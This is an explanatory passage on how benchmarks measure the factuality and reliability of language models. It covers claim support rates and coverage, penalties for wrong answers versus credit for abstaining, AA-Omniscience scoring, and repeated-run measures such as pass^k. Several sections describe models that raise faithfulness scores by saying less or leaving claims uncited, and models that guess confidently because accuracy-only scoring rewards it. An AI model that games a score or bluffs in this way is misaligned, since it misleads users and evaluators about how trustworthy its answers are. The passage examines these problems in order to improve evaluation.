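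A support rate can't replace the four-cell table, because it gives every claim the same weight. In the Forth Bridge example, the cited page supports one claim in three, the year that work began. If the page gave only the opening year instead, the support rate would still be one third, but the user would have evidence for the fact they asked about. The table shows this difference if the designers define a faithful answer as one whose sources support at least the final answer.

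Unsupported claims can also differ in important ways. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gives models a short statistical brief about the streets around a point on a map and asks them to describe the area. Perez labels every claim by its source (the brief or outside knowledge) and by whether it is correct, which gives four categories. In a made-up passage about central Paris, three of the six claims report the brief correctly. The fourth puts the number of restaurants above 90, when the brief lists 79. The fifth places the area in the Marais, which is true but not in the brief, and the last mentions three metro stations, though the brief has no information about metro stations. The support rate is 50%, but the other half includes a misreading, a correct piece of background knowledge and an invention. A developer would want to fix the misreading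 and the invention in different ways and might leave the background knowledge alone. Perez publishes a profile of all four categories instead of merging them into one score.

### Averages over claims and averages over answers

After graders have judged every claim, a benchmark's designers still have to decide how to combine the verdicts. Min and colleagues average within each answer before they average across answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their method, describes the score as all supported facts divided by all facts, which pools the claims. Suppose a model writes one answer with two claims, both supported, and another with 18 claims, of which nine are supported. The average over answers is 75%, but the pooled figure is 55%, because the long answer supplies most of the claims. Designers can reasonably report the score for a typical answer or for a typical claim,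 but readers can't interpret it without knowing which they chose.

The treatment of abstentions can matter just as much. FActScore excludes prompts that a model declines to answer. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of prompts, compared with 0.5% for InstructGPT. The breakdown by Min and colleagues shows that keeping abstentions in the total lowers ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0% and InstructGPT's from 42.5% to 42.3%. This cuts ChatGPT's lead from about 16 points to about 8.

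Evaluation methods also differ in how they treat partial support. Min and colleagues avoid the category as too subjective and split claims finely enough that each should pass or fail. The grading prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question answering on company documents, gives a claim half credit when the documents contain related evidence that doesn't fully confirm it. It also counts common knowledge as supported. An answer with four supported claims, four partly supported and two unsupported scores 60% under this rule and 40% under a strict one. Claim checkers have quirks too, and the one tested in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim.

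A support rate needs a short description of what counted as a claim, what the graders checked claims against and which answers they included. In *Orbit AI*, Gupta and colleagues tell readers not to compare faithfulness figures directly across all configurations, because the number and type of responses behind the figures vary.

### From supported claims to supported answers

A model can have a high support rate per claim but produce few fully supported answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a 20-claim answer has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being fully supported.

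| Claims in the answer | Fully supported, at 95% per claim | Fully supported, at 99% per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |

The biographies Min and colleagues collected contained between 26 and 41 facts on average, so the lower rows of the table are realistic. For nine out of ten 20-claim answers to be fully supported, about 99.5% of individual claims would have to be supported.

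But errors are unlikely to be independent. Take 100 answers of 20 claims each, with 100 unsupported claims among the 2,000. If every answer contains one of them, no answer is fully supported. If all 100 are in the same five answers, the other 95 are fully supported. The support rate is 95% in both cases. As with accuracy and the joint rate, the same support rate is compatible with a wide range of shares of fully supported answers, so that share has to be published too.

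In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the sources that models cite for medical answers support those answers. They report both the percentage of statements supported by at least one source in the same response and the percentage of responses in which every statement is supported. For GPT-4 with web retrieval, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

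These two results suggest that the unsupported statements clustered. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 49% of responses with two statements would be fully supported, and only 17% of those with five. Slightly more than half of the real responses were fully supported, so unless most were very short, some contained several unsupported statements and many contained none. Clustering matters to a doctor because a response with one bad citation is more likely to contain others, and detecting it requires both percentages.

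### Raising the support rate by saying less

The strongest objection to claim support is that a model can improve its score by leaving things out. If it makes one safe claim and stops, its support rate is 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their own score has this weakness, because it checks only the facts a model states. In many benchmarks, accuracy guards against the worst cases, since an answer that omits the expected fact is wrong. Gao and colleagues tried to game ALCE by returning only the first two sentences of the top search result and citing it. These responses had almost perfect citation scores but scored poorly for correctness because they contained few of the expected answers.

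Accuracy offers less protection when the final answer is only a small part of what the user needs. Someone who asks which of two drugs to take may get the right name and one well-sourced sentence about it, with nothing on side effects. That answer would score perfectly on both accuracy and support. Coverage, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, would reflect the omission, but measuring it requires a list of those facts, which nobody has for most topics.

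Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, chose subjects where such a list exists. Timing data from Formula 1 races records when each driver stopped for tyres, which tyres they took and where they finished. Software can use this data to list the checkable facts that a good explanation of a team's decision should contain. For example, when a driver stops before a rival to gain time on fresh tyres, the list includes the lap on which each driver stopped, whether the move worked and how much time it gained. Santillana gave six models the data for a sample of 207 decisions and asked for explanations in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and software compared them with the list.

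Two of the resulting figures are the claim support rate, which Santillana calls precision, and coverage, which Santillana calls recall. The third is F1, a standard way to combine such a pair: twice their product divided by their sum. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't make up for poor coverage with excellent support. These are the Portuguese results, in order of support:

| Model | Claim support rate | Coverage | F1 |
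|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Ranking the models by F1, which counts coverage as well as claim support, moves grok-4.3 from first to last and claude-sonnet-4-6 from last to first. The rise of claude-sonnet-4-6 is much more convincing than the fall of grok-4.3, which Santillana emphasises. Although its claims had the least support, claude-sonnet-4-6 stated 84% of the relevant facts, and no other model stated much more than half. In contrast, grok-4.3 led on support by only 0.001, and only 0.04 separates the bottom five models on F1.

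The results were different in English, where grok-4.3 covered 84% of the facts and had the highest F1, while claude-sonnet-4-6 had the best-supported claims. A content filter blocked about a third of the English prompts sent to grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so those two were not tested on quite the same prompts as the others. How much a model leaves out can evidently vary with the language of the question, which is another reason to measure coverage instead of assuming it.

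Santillana repeated the test with 150 US weather records per language, where the relevant facts are temperature, wind, chance of rain and the state of the sky. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest support rate of five models, at 0.864, but easily the highest F1, at 0.857. It covered 85% of the facts, while each of the others covered around half. The ranking of models therefore depends on the metric for weather records as well as for motor racing.

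Santillana tested whether the prompt caused the omissions by telling five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Santillana takes this as proof that the prompt was not the cause. But grok-4.3's coverage fell from 0.84 to 0.27, which is odd enough to raise doubts about the scoring. Santillana reports that failed extractions had earlier counted as zero coverage and had briefly reversed a ranking, until a second scoring run corrected them. The evidence for the reordering under the ordinary prompt is stronger, because an extractor from a different developer ranked the models in the same order.

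Coverage is also limited, because Santillana's checker recognises only the kinds of fact on its list. One model achieved a perfect support rate even though it named Verstappen as a driver's teammate and described the effect on the title race, neither of which was in the data it had received. Small models that Santillana trained on template explanations reached an F1 of about 0.98, higher than every leading model, largely by reproducing the templates. A high F1 shows that an answer contains the listed facts and few errors about them, but a user might still find it a poor explanation.

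### Three figures for a research agent

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) makes a similar case for systems that search for papers and write a brief with citations. Chaganti ran a four-billion-parameter model, small enough for a laptop, on 63 research questions taken from recent machine-learning papers, and took each paper's references as the list of sources a good brief should use. Chaganti reports the share of cited claims that the cited source supports (faithfulness), the share of the listed sources that the brief cites (recall) and the product of the two, called trustworthy coverage.

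The experiment varied how much of each source the model could read and whether it received the listed papers or only what a search engine found.

| Sources | Characters shown per source | Faithfulness | Recall | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |
| Listed papers | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
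| Listed papers | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |

At 1,500 characters, faithfulness is practically the same with either set of sources, even though the briefs that relied on the search engine left out about 60% of the relevant papers. A reader who saw only the faithfulness column would wrongly conclude that the search engine did no harm. The combined figure can't replace the other two either, because it is almost equal in the second and third rows, where the problems are different. In the second row, the model supported its claims fairly well but missed most of the papers, so a developer would need to improve the search. In the third, it found most of the papers but supported few of its claims, so the developer would need to show it more text.

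In a separate test with shorter briefs, Chaganti deleted the claims that a checker found unsupported. Faithfulness rose from 0.437 to 0.689, but recall fell from 0.385 to 0.267 because deleting the claims also removed their citations. Trustworthy coverage rose only slightly, from 0.168 to 0.184. The test shows that a system can score higher on faithfulness by saying less. A report that published only the faithfulness figure could claim a gain of 25 points without disclosing that the system now cited fewer of the papers it should have.

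A model can also keep claims from being counted by leaving them uncited. Chaganti calculates faithfulness only for cited claims, and 54% of sentences in the briefs with search results and 1,500 characters had no citation. ALCE prevents this by giving uncited sentences a zero. A benchmark that scores only cited claims should report the uncited share next to the result, as Chaganti does.

Chaganti tested one small model with one random seed, and a paper's reference list is an imperfect guide to what a good brief must cite. These problems limit how far the numbers apply to other systems, but they matter less for the argument about reporting. One realistic case is enough to support that argument, if faithfulness stays the same or rises while the system gets no better at finding the right sources.

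Where no list of relevant facts exists, designers can at least publish how many prompts a model answered and how many claims it made per answer, as Min and colleagues did. In Santillana's Portuguese results, grok-4.3 made 4.3 claims per explanation and claude-sonnet-4-6 made 11.7, which would have alerted readers to the difference in coverage. But the count is only a warning sign, because models with similar counts can differ widely in coverage. Santillana's small trained models covered 97% of the facts with 5.6 claims per explanation, while gpt-5.5 covered 53% with 5.9 claims in English.

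## The case for changing the headline score itself

Adding a claim support rate or a four-cell table still leaves models ranked by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, doubt that such additions change much. A model that says "I don't know" more often usually scores lower on accuracy, which determines the order on most leaderboards. One extra benchmark that rewards caution can't make up for lower scores on all the others. The researchers therefore propose changing how benchmarks calculate the main score.

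Kalai and colleagues target confident falsehoods, which they call hallucinations. Unlike Maynez and colleagues, they don't apply the word to true statements. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

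### Why guessing pays

If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct is worth 0.1 points on average, while an abstention is worth zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this more generally. If abstaining always scores zero and one of a finite list of possible answers must be right, then at least one of them has some chance of scoring, so abstaining is never the best choice. Students guess for the same reason on exams that don't deduct points for wrong answers.

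Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, designs and training methods, so they tend to keep the versions of a language model that guess. This doesn't require the model to have learned that guessing raises its score.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the problem won't fade as models learn more, because accuracy will never reach 100%. Some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model will invent some facts after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word, even if its training text contains no errors. Their proof uses the model as a detector of true statements, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They show that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which the detector misclassifies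 statements. Birthdays are hard to classify because, unlike spelling, they follow no pattern that a detector can learn. In a simplified setting, they find that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This result applies to models straight after that first stage. Later training can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know, but doing so will lower its accuracy.

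### Giving credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and *t* for an abstention, where *t* is at least 0 and less than 1. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score is *p* if it answers and *t* if it abstains, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain.

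Negative marking gives the same incentive. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so the two rules set the same threshold when:

t = L/(1 + L), or equivalently L = t/(1 − t)

Subtracting *t* from a score on the first scale and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the score on the second scale, so both rules rank models identically.

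Two hypothetical models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 30.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Equivalent credit for abstaining (t) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −60 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −300 | −80 |

A scores 60 − 40*L* and B scores 55 − 15*L*, so A leads only when *L* is below 0.2, which corresponds to a threshold of one in six. A answered 30 more questions than B and got five more right and 25 more wrong, so about one in six of the extra answers were right. B is the better choice for anyone who would rather hear "I don't know" than an answer with those odds. At a penalty of 9, both models score below zero, which is what a model would score by abstaining on all 100 questions.

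### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule in the prompt. If designers only subtracted marks after the test, the model would answer without knowing that errors were penalized. For a penalty of 1, the prompt might include the rule that a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess. An ordinary "closed rubric" question doesn't include the scoring rule.

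Two OpenAI models show the difference this can make. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first. When Kalai and colleagues added the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on the ordinary test only because it abstained more often.

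GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of its additional answers was right. A user would rarely want that change, but it raises the accuracy score. Even a benchmark that keeps accuracy as its headline score would be fairer if its prompt said that abstentions earn nothing. Otherwise, the score partly reflects how each model behaves without being told the scoring rules.

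### The consistency-check experiment

Kalai and colleagues ran a simple safeguard on four models in February 2026 to see which changes to a model each kind of score would encourage. The model answers a question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. The researchers compared each model with and without the check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. These are the average scores for penalties of 0 and 1, with each arrow pointing from the score without the check to the score with it.

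| Model | Closed rubric, penalty 0 (accuracy) | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

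The check lowered every model's accuracy, but it also lowered the share of questions each model got wrong (the first column minus the second). That share fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who went by accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two thirds of the errors in three of these models.

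With open rubrics, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, with one exception, but not nearly often enough.

The improvement at a penalty of zero is less impressive than it sounds because it came from a different procedure. Abstaining can't raise accuracy, so for that condition the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The closed-rubric column also shows that, at a penalty of 1, the check scores higher without any change to the questions, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive.

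Stating the penalty improves scores even without the check. At a penalty of 1, explaining the scoring in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy when the prompt told it to guess, which brought it close to GPT-5 and Grok 4. Much of its deficit on the ordinary test therefore came from caution about guessing, as with GPT-5-mini.

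Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised and warn against using it to compare the models, which ran on default settings. It involved no model training. It shows which version of a model would do better under each score, but nobody has tested whether developers would follow a new headline score, or whether models trained on it would hallucinate less in ordinary use. Three authors work for a company whose products compete on these leaderboards, though the central argument is arithmetic that anyone can check and the code is public.

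### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings, has used a penalised headline score since November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the first version of the test. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, each with a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct. Models answer from memory, without documents or search tools, and a judge model sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The Omniscience Index is then:

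index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The index applies a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and gives no credit for partial answers or abstentions. Scores run from −100 to 100. The prompt states that admitting not knowing is better than answering wrongly, but it doesn't give the size of the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open.

Of the 36 models in the first results, three scored above zero on the index. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Its accuracy and index score imply that it got about 31% of the questions wrong. The same arithmetic gives GPT-5 a wrong-answer rate of about 49% and an index score of about −10.

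Jackson and colleagues also publish a hallucination rate, which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, but it is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong. In the invented example above, model A's hallucination rate is 100% because it never abstained, even though 60% of its answers were right. Model B's rate is 33%.

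Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, renames the index "Net Score" and drops questions that had become too easy to show differences between models. The company warns that most models score lower as a result, so readers shouldn't compare scores across the two versions. The test now has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

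Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon repeat the pattern of A and B almost exactly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, because otherwise its net score would have been in the top three.

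### Who decides what an error costs

A penalty of 1 means that one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Nothing in the test data supports that choice over another. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm an error does depends on the situation. For example, making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up a lift's weight limit. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but without numerical values.

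The size of the penalty can decide which model comes first. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.1 by eight points. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might lower the penalty to 0.5. On the current figures, that would put the two models practically in a tie, with Claude at about 57 and Gemini at about 56.

They considered the change because a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and taken fourth place out of 36, which they list as a limitation. No tested model came close to this. Even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. Fourth place is correct if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because a model that is wrong more often than right is then worse than one that never answers. If fourth place seems absurd, a penalty of 1 probably overstates the harm. Adjusting the penalty until the table looks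 reasonable is a legitimate way to work out how harmful one thinks errors are, but it also gives designers some control over the result.

Using accuracy also involves this judgement, because it sets the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. Few people asking about a drug dose would agree that a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. The objection therefore applies to any single penalty, including the current one. Kalai and colleagues recommend testing across a range of penalties, which also shows whether a model abstains more often when the penalty is higher. A simpler option is to publish the numbers of correct, wrong and abstained responses, so that readers can calculate the score for any penalty they choose. Those scores would hold only for the prompt the designers used, because a model told the penalty might have abstained more or less often.

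Designers also have to decide what counts as abstaining. In one example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, a model replies that it doesn't know who first proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it might have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as not attempted. The same rule would protect the model from a penalty if both names were wrong, although a reader may well remember the names and forget the disclaimer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave out such hedged answers. They also concede that closed rubrics have an advantage, because real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be, and a model that abstains sensibly when the prompt states the penalty may still bluff when it doesn't.

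### What one combined number leaves out

A net score of zero can come from a model that gets half the questions right and half wrong, or from one that never answers. In a less extreme case from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the Omniscience Index with a score of 13, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 10. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 54% and its hallucination rate 88%, compared with 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro led because it answered more questions correctly, even though it also gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions, against about 33% for Claude Opus 4.5. A buyer who read the index as a measure of caution would have been misled. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer instead of 1, Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored higher.

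Press coverage of that result is some evidence against the premise that people ignore secondary figures. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explained that the score mainly reflected accuracy, and noted in the rest of its headline that hallucination rates remained high. The reporters could do this because Artificial Analysis published the component figures alongside the overall score.

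Artificial Analysis doesn't use the net score in its own overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 of the index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate (100% minus the rate) a weight of 5%. The incentive these weights create is hard to see. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and it earns 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 of the 15 available points. If it also answers ten of the questions it skipped and gets seven right, its net score rises from 40 to 44, but its hallucination rate rises to 23 out of 33, or about 70%, and its contribution to the Intelligence Index falls to about 8.2. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, anyone can read the threshold for answering directly from *t*.

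### Correct answers without support

Penalising errors doesn't lower the score of a correct answer that lacks support. The Forth Bridge reply earns full marks at any penalty, even though its citation doesn't support the date. The consistency check would probably miss it too, because a model that has learned the date 1890 will give it twice. AA-Omniscience's prompt asks for just the answer with no explanation, so there is no support to examine. Unlike these scores, a faithfulness rate addresses correct answers that nobody can verify.

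A headline score can reflect whether a response is supported by its source, if the grading rule requires it. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document and a request. Judge models first check whether the response adequately addresses the request, then whether the document supports what it says. A response counts only if it passes both checks. The first check stops a model from scoring well with a single sentence that the document supports but that doesn't adequately address the request.

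Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule to legal work. Its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey has 120 tasks in 24 practice areas, and judges compare each document with the task's source files. According to Artificial Analysis, a document that meets every other requirement but contains a material hallucination receives no credit. This comes close to what a law firm needs, because only complete work without material hallucinations counts.

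The table shows how three headline rules treat the same kinds of answer, assuming that each answer other than the abstention addresses the request.

| Answer | Accuracy | Net score (penalty 1) | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but unsupported | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong but supported by a mistaken document | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong and unsupported | 0 | −1 | 0 |
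| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FACTS Grounding separates the first two rows, unlike the other rules. But it compares responses with the document rather than an answer key, so an error copied from the document passes. It also gives an abstention zero, the same score as an invented answer. A model that is unsure what the document supports therefore loses nothing by guessing, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues set out to remove.

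Designers could combine the approaches by giving 1 for an answer that is correct and supported, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for an error. They would also have to choose a score for the second row, where the answer is correct but unsupported. To a lawyer who must cite a source, a correct answer with a useless citation may be worth no more than an abstention, but in a pub quiz it deserves full marks.

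## The case for repeated runs, calibration and error bars

Giving credit only for correct, supported answers doesn't show whether a model would earn that credit again. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser and colleagues observe that benchmarks for these agents typically report one accuracy figure from one run. A law firm that gets a sound answer on Monday can't tell from that figure whether it would get one to the same question on Tuesday. On the fourth view, reliability is a property of a model's behaviour over many runs.

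### Success on every run

All-runs success is the share of questions a model answers correctly on every one of *k* attempts. It can distinguish models that have the same average accuracy. Suppose one model always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Both have an average accuracy of 90%, but the first model's all-runs success stays at 90% while the second's falls as *k* grows. τ-bench used this measure in 2024 under the name pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, which counts a question if at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds.

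| Attempts per question | Fixed failures: right every time | Random failures: right every time | Random failures: right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 90% | 43% | over 99.9% |

If *p* is a model's chance of success on a given question, accuracy is the average of *p* over all questions, and all-runs success over *k* runs is the average of *p*ᵏ. For a model with accuracy *A*, all-runs success is between *A*ᵏ and *A*. The two models are at the ends of that range, and real models fall between them.

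Whether low all-runs success is the worse fault depends on how the model is used. With the model that fails at random, a user can ask three times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 97% of the time. Asking again does nothing for the model with fixed failures, but its user can learn which questions to avoid, and an engineer can investigate a failure that happens every time. Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish supervised agents from those that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but they would not accept it as an autonomous system.

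Developers have started to report all-runs success themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports. Given that figure alone, its accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, so both all-runs success and accuracy need to be published.

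### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around repeated success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 text and picture prompts, in 20 categories, that people find easy. In one, the model sees some coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, described in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four, each developed from a seed prompt that had to be simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

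The top five of the 18 models tested were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and succeeded at least once in every family of four closely related prompts. On family pass^4, which requires consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. The 80.5% score implies that the measure involves more than one attempt at each prompt, because with one attempt per prompt, a model that failed 4% of attempts could fail at most 16% of families. Across all 18 models, the gap between at-least-once and consistent success ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

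Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored best and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon came third. He gives at-least-once success of 99.3% to 100% for the top twelve models. Kelly and colleagues' chart has a slightly wider range, 98.5% to 100%, because it covers a different twelve models, four from each of three developers. Rojas also writes that even the best model gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong, but the figure is one in thirteen families, and a single error can fail a whole family.

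Part of the gap between success in at least one run and success in all runs comes from how the two measures are defined. A model with a 97% chance of success on every attempt will almost always succeed at least once in four attempts, but it will succeed on all four only 89% of the time. Over 16 attempts, its all-runs success falls to 61%, even though the model is no worse. Readers can therefore learn little from a published gap unless they know the number of attempts.

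The scores also don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions in general, because the designers looked for prompts on which failure would be surprising. Google is now inviting the public to submit more everyday questions that today's models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than with text. Someone who only gives a model text should therefore expect fewer failures than the overall figure suggests, and would find results by category more useful. The exam does show that models with almost the same accuracy can differ noticeably in how dependably they repeat it. The top five are within about two points of each other on single attempts but 12 points apart on the strict measure.

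### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as more than repeated success. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control assess their systems, and found four recurring concerns: consistency (behaving the same way each time), robustness (working under imperfect conditions), predictability (giving warning of failures) and safety (doing limited harm when failures occur). They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

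| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether attempts use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether attempts take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and similar quantities are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
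| | Environment | Accuracy after harmless format changes, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | Both of these at once |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
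| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Some of the metrics have practical uses. A company budgeting for an agent needs to know whether the same request will use 1,000 tokens (the units of text developers charge for) on one run and 50,000 on the next. It also needs to know, before its customers find out, whether the agent can handle "Friday morning" but not "Friday AM".

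Outcome consistency for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all succeed, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because the measure counts repeated failure as consistent.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

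The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026; the preprint covered 14. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also tested the agents with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that had a 20% chance of failing. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a judge model checked whether it had broken any rules.

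### How far reliability lagged accuracy

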